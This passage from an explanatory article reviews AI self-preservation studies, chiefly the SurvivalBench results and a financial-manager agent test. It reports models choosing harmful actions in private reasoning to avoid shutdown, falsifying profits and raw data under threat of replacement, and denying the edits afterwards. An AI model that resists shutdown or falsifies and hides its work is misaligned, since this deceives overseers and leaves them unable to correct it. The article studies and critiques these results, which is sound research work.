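In other experiments, the threat is that people will switch the model off or replace it. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SurvivalBench, a test that combines 20 fields of work, 10 roles for an AI system and 5 crises, such as bankruptcy or a superior competitor. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a scenario for each of the 1,000 combinations. The model under test has to choose between a lawful action that may lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that keeps it running.

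Each model gives two answers, one with the "superficial thoughts" it would show users and one with the "true inner thoughts" that nobody will see. For 9 of the 20 models, the table shows the share of harmful choices for each type of answer and the share of scenarios in which the model refused to choose.

| Model | Harmful, public answer | Harmful, private answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
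| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 13.4% | 88.9% | 0.1% |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.9% | 43.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 25.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 67.9% |

Asking a model for two sets of thoughts encourages it to make them different, so the high private figures may be less alarming than they look. Qwen3-30B-Thinking chose harm far more often in public than in private, which makes little sense as concealment. Lu and colleagues also asked three smaller models for a single answer, and all three chose harm less often than they had in private. The rate was 4.1 per cent instead of 45.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.2 instead of 25.8 for Qwen3-8B, and 6.3 instead of 14.0 for a small DeepSeek model.

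Every scenario contains a threat of shutdown, so the main results cannot show how much the threat contributes to harmful choices. Lu and colleagues came closer to testing this by adding text that told the three smaller models that fulfilling their mission was the most important thing and that shutdown would leave them inactive and useless. Harmful choices rose from 8.2 to 46.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B, from 4.1 to 9.9 per cent for Llama and from 6.3 to 14.1 per cent for the DeepSeek model. The added text made behaviour worse, but either the emphasis on the mission or the description of shutdown could be responsible.

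The scenarios also make misconduct easy to choose. The instructions for writing them required the harmful option to be nearly undetectable and its description to omit any bad consequences. To test whether this explained the results, Lu and colleagues removed the described actions and then the two options altogether. Models still produced risky behaviour at comparable rates when the wrongdoing was not spelled out.

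### An accountant facing dismissal

Lu and colleagues also gave four models a longer task with real files to edit. Each model acted as a company's financial manager and reported its profits for five years, one year at a time. The company made money in the first two years and lost money in the next three. In the prompt, the researchers warned that the board would replace the agent after consecutive losses. They also told the agent, as a secret, that the board compared reports with the raw data but nobody monitored changes to the data.

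All the reports for the profitable years were accurate. Across five runs of each of the four models, agents invented a profit in 7 of 20 reports in the first loss-making year, 10 in the second and 14 in the third. They often changed the raw data to match. When the researchers later asked about it, every model except GLM-4.5 denied having changed anything.

Misconduct may have risen because each loss brought the agent closer to dismissal. But all the years took place in a single conversation, so an agent that lied in the first bad year had a reason to lie again in the next, to cover up the first lie. Agents also had nothing to hide in the good years. A better comparison would give agents the same losses with and without the threat of dismissal.

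The researchers then added a second threat, that the agent would also lose its job if it did not work fairly. GLM-4.5 stopped inventing profits and Qwen3-235B invented them in only one run of five, but DeepSeek-V3.1 still did so in four and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five. This threat has the same weakness as the penalty for trampling flowers when the camera is off, because an agent told in the prompt that nobody is watching the data can keep its job and avoid punishment for fraud by falsifying the data well.

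### Acting a part and recognising a test

These models may be playing characters. They were trained on many stories about starving people and machines that resist being switched off, and the prompts resemble the openings of such stories. GPT-4o's response to the word "game" supports this explanation, as does the effect of asking for secret thoughts. If so, the claim that the models have a survival instinct is weaker. The explanation matters less to anyone who gives a model control of real files, because a false report misleads the board whatever the model's reasons for writing it.

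Lu and colleagues found some evidence of a common cause inside the networks. In three small models, they identified a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation. Strengthening the pattern made harmful choices more common, and weakening it made them rarer. These results don't show whether the pattern reflects a motive or a role the models are playing, and Lu and colleagues avoid claiming that the models have a personality.

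Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. The SurvivalBench prompt makes this easy by opening with "This is a scenario simulation". A model might then choose the harmful option because nobody can get hurt, or refuse because the question looks like a trap. Brazilek and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by leaving animals off the briefing's list of what would count. A model trying to maximise its score therefore has no direct reason to spare them, although models given the moral briefing are told that their morality will be scored.

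Running the same prompt more often solves only part of the problem of small samples. Ten runs of one model show how consistently it responds to one description of danger, but another description may produce a different response, as the HarvestBench briefings did. SurvivalBench covers many more situations than the other studies, but a single model wrote all of its situations to the same plan. To separate the effect of pressure from the effect of wording, researchers would have to describe each level of danger in many ways and compare the average responses at each level.
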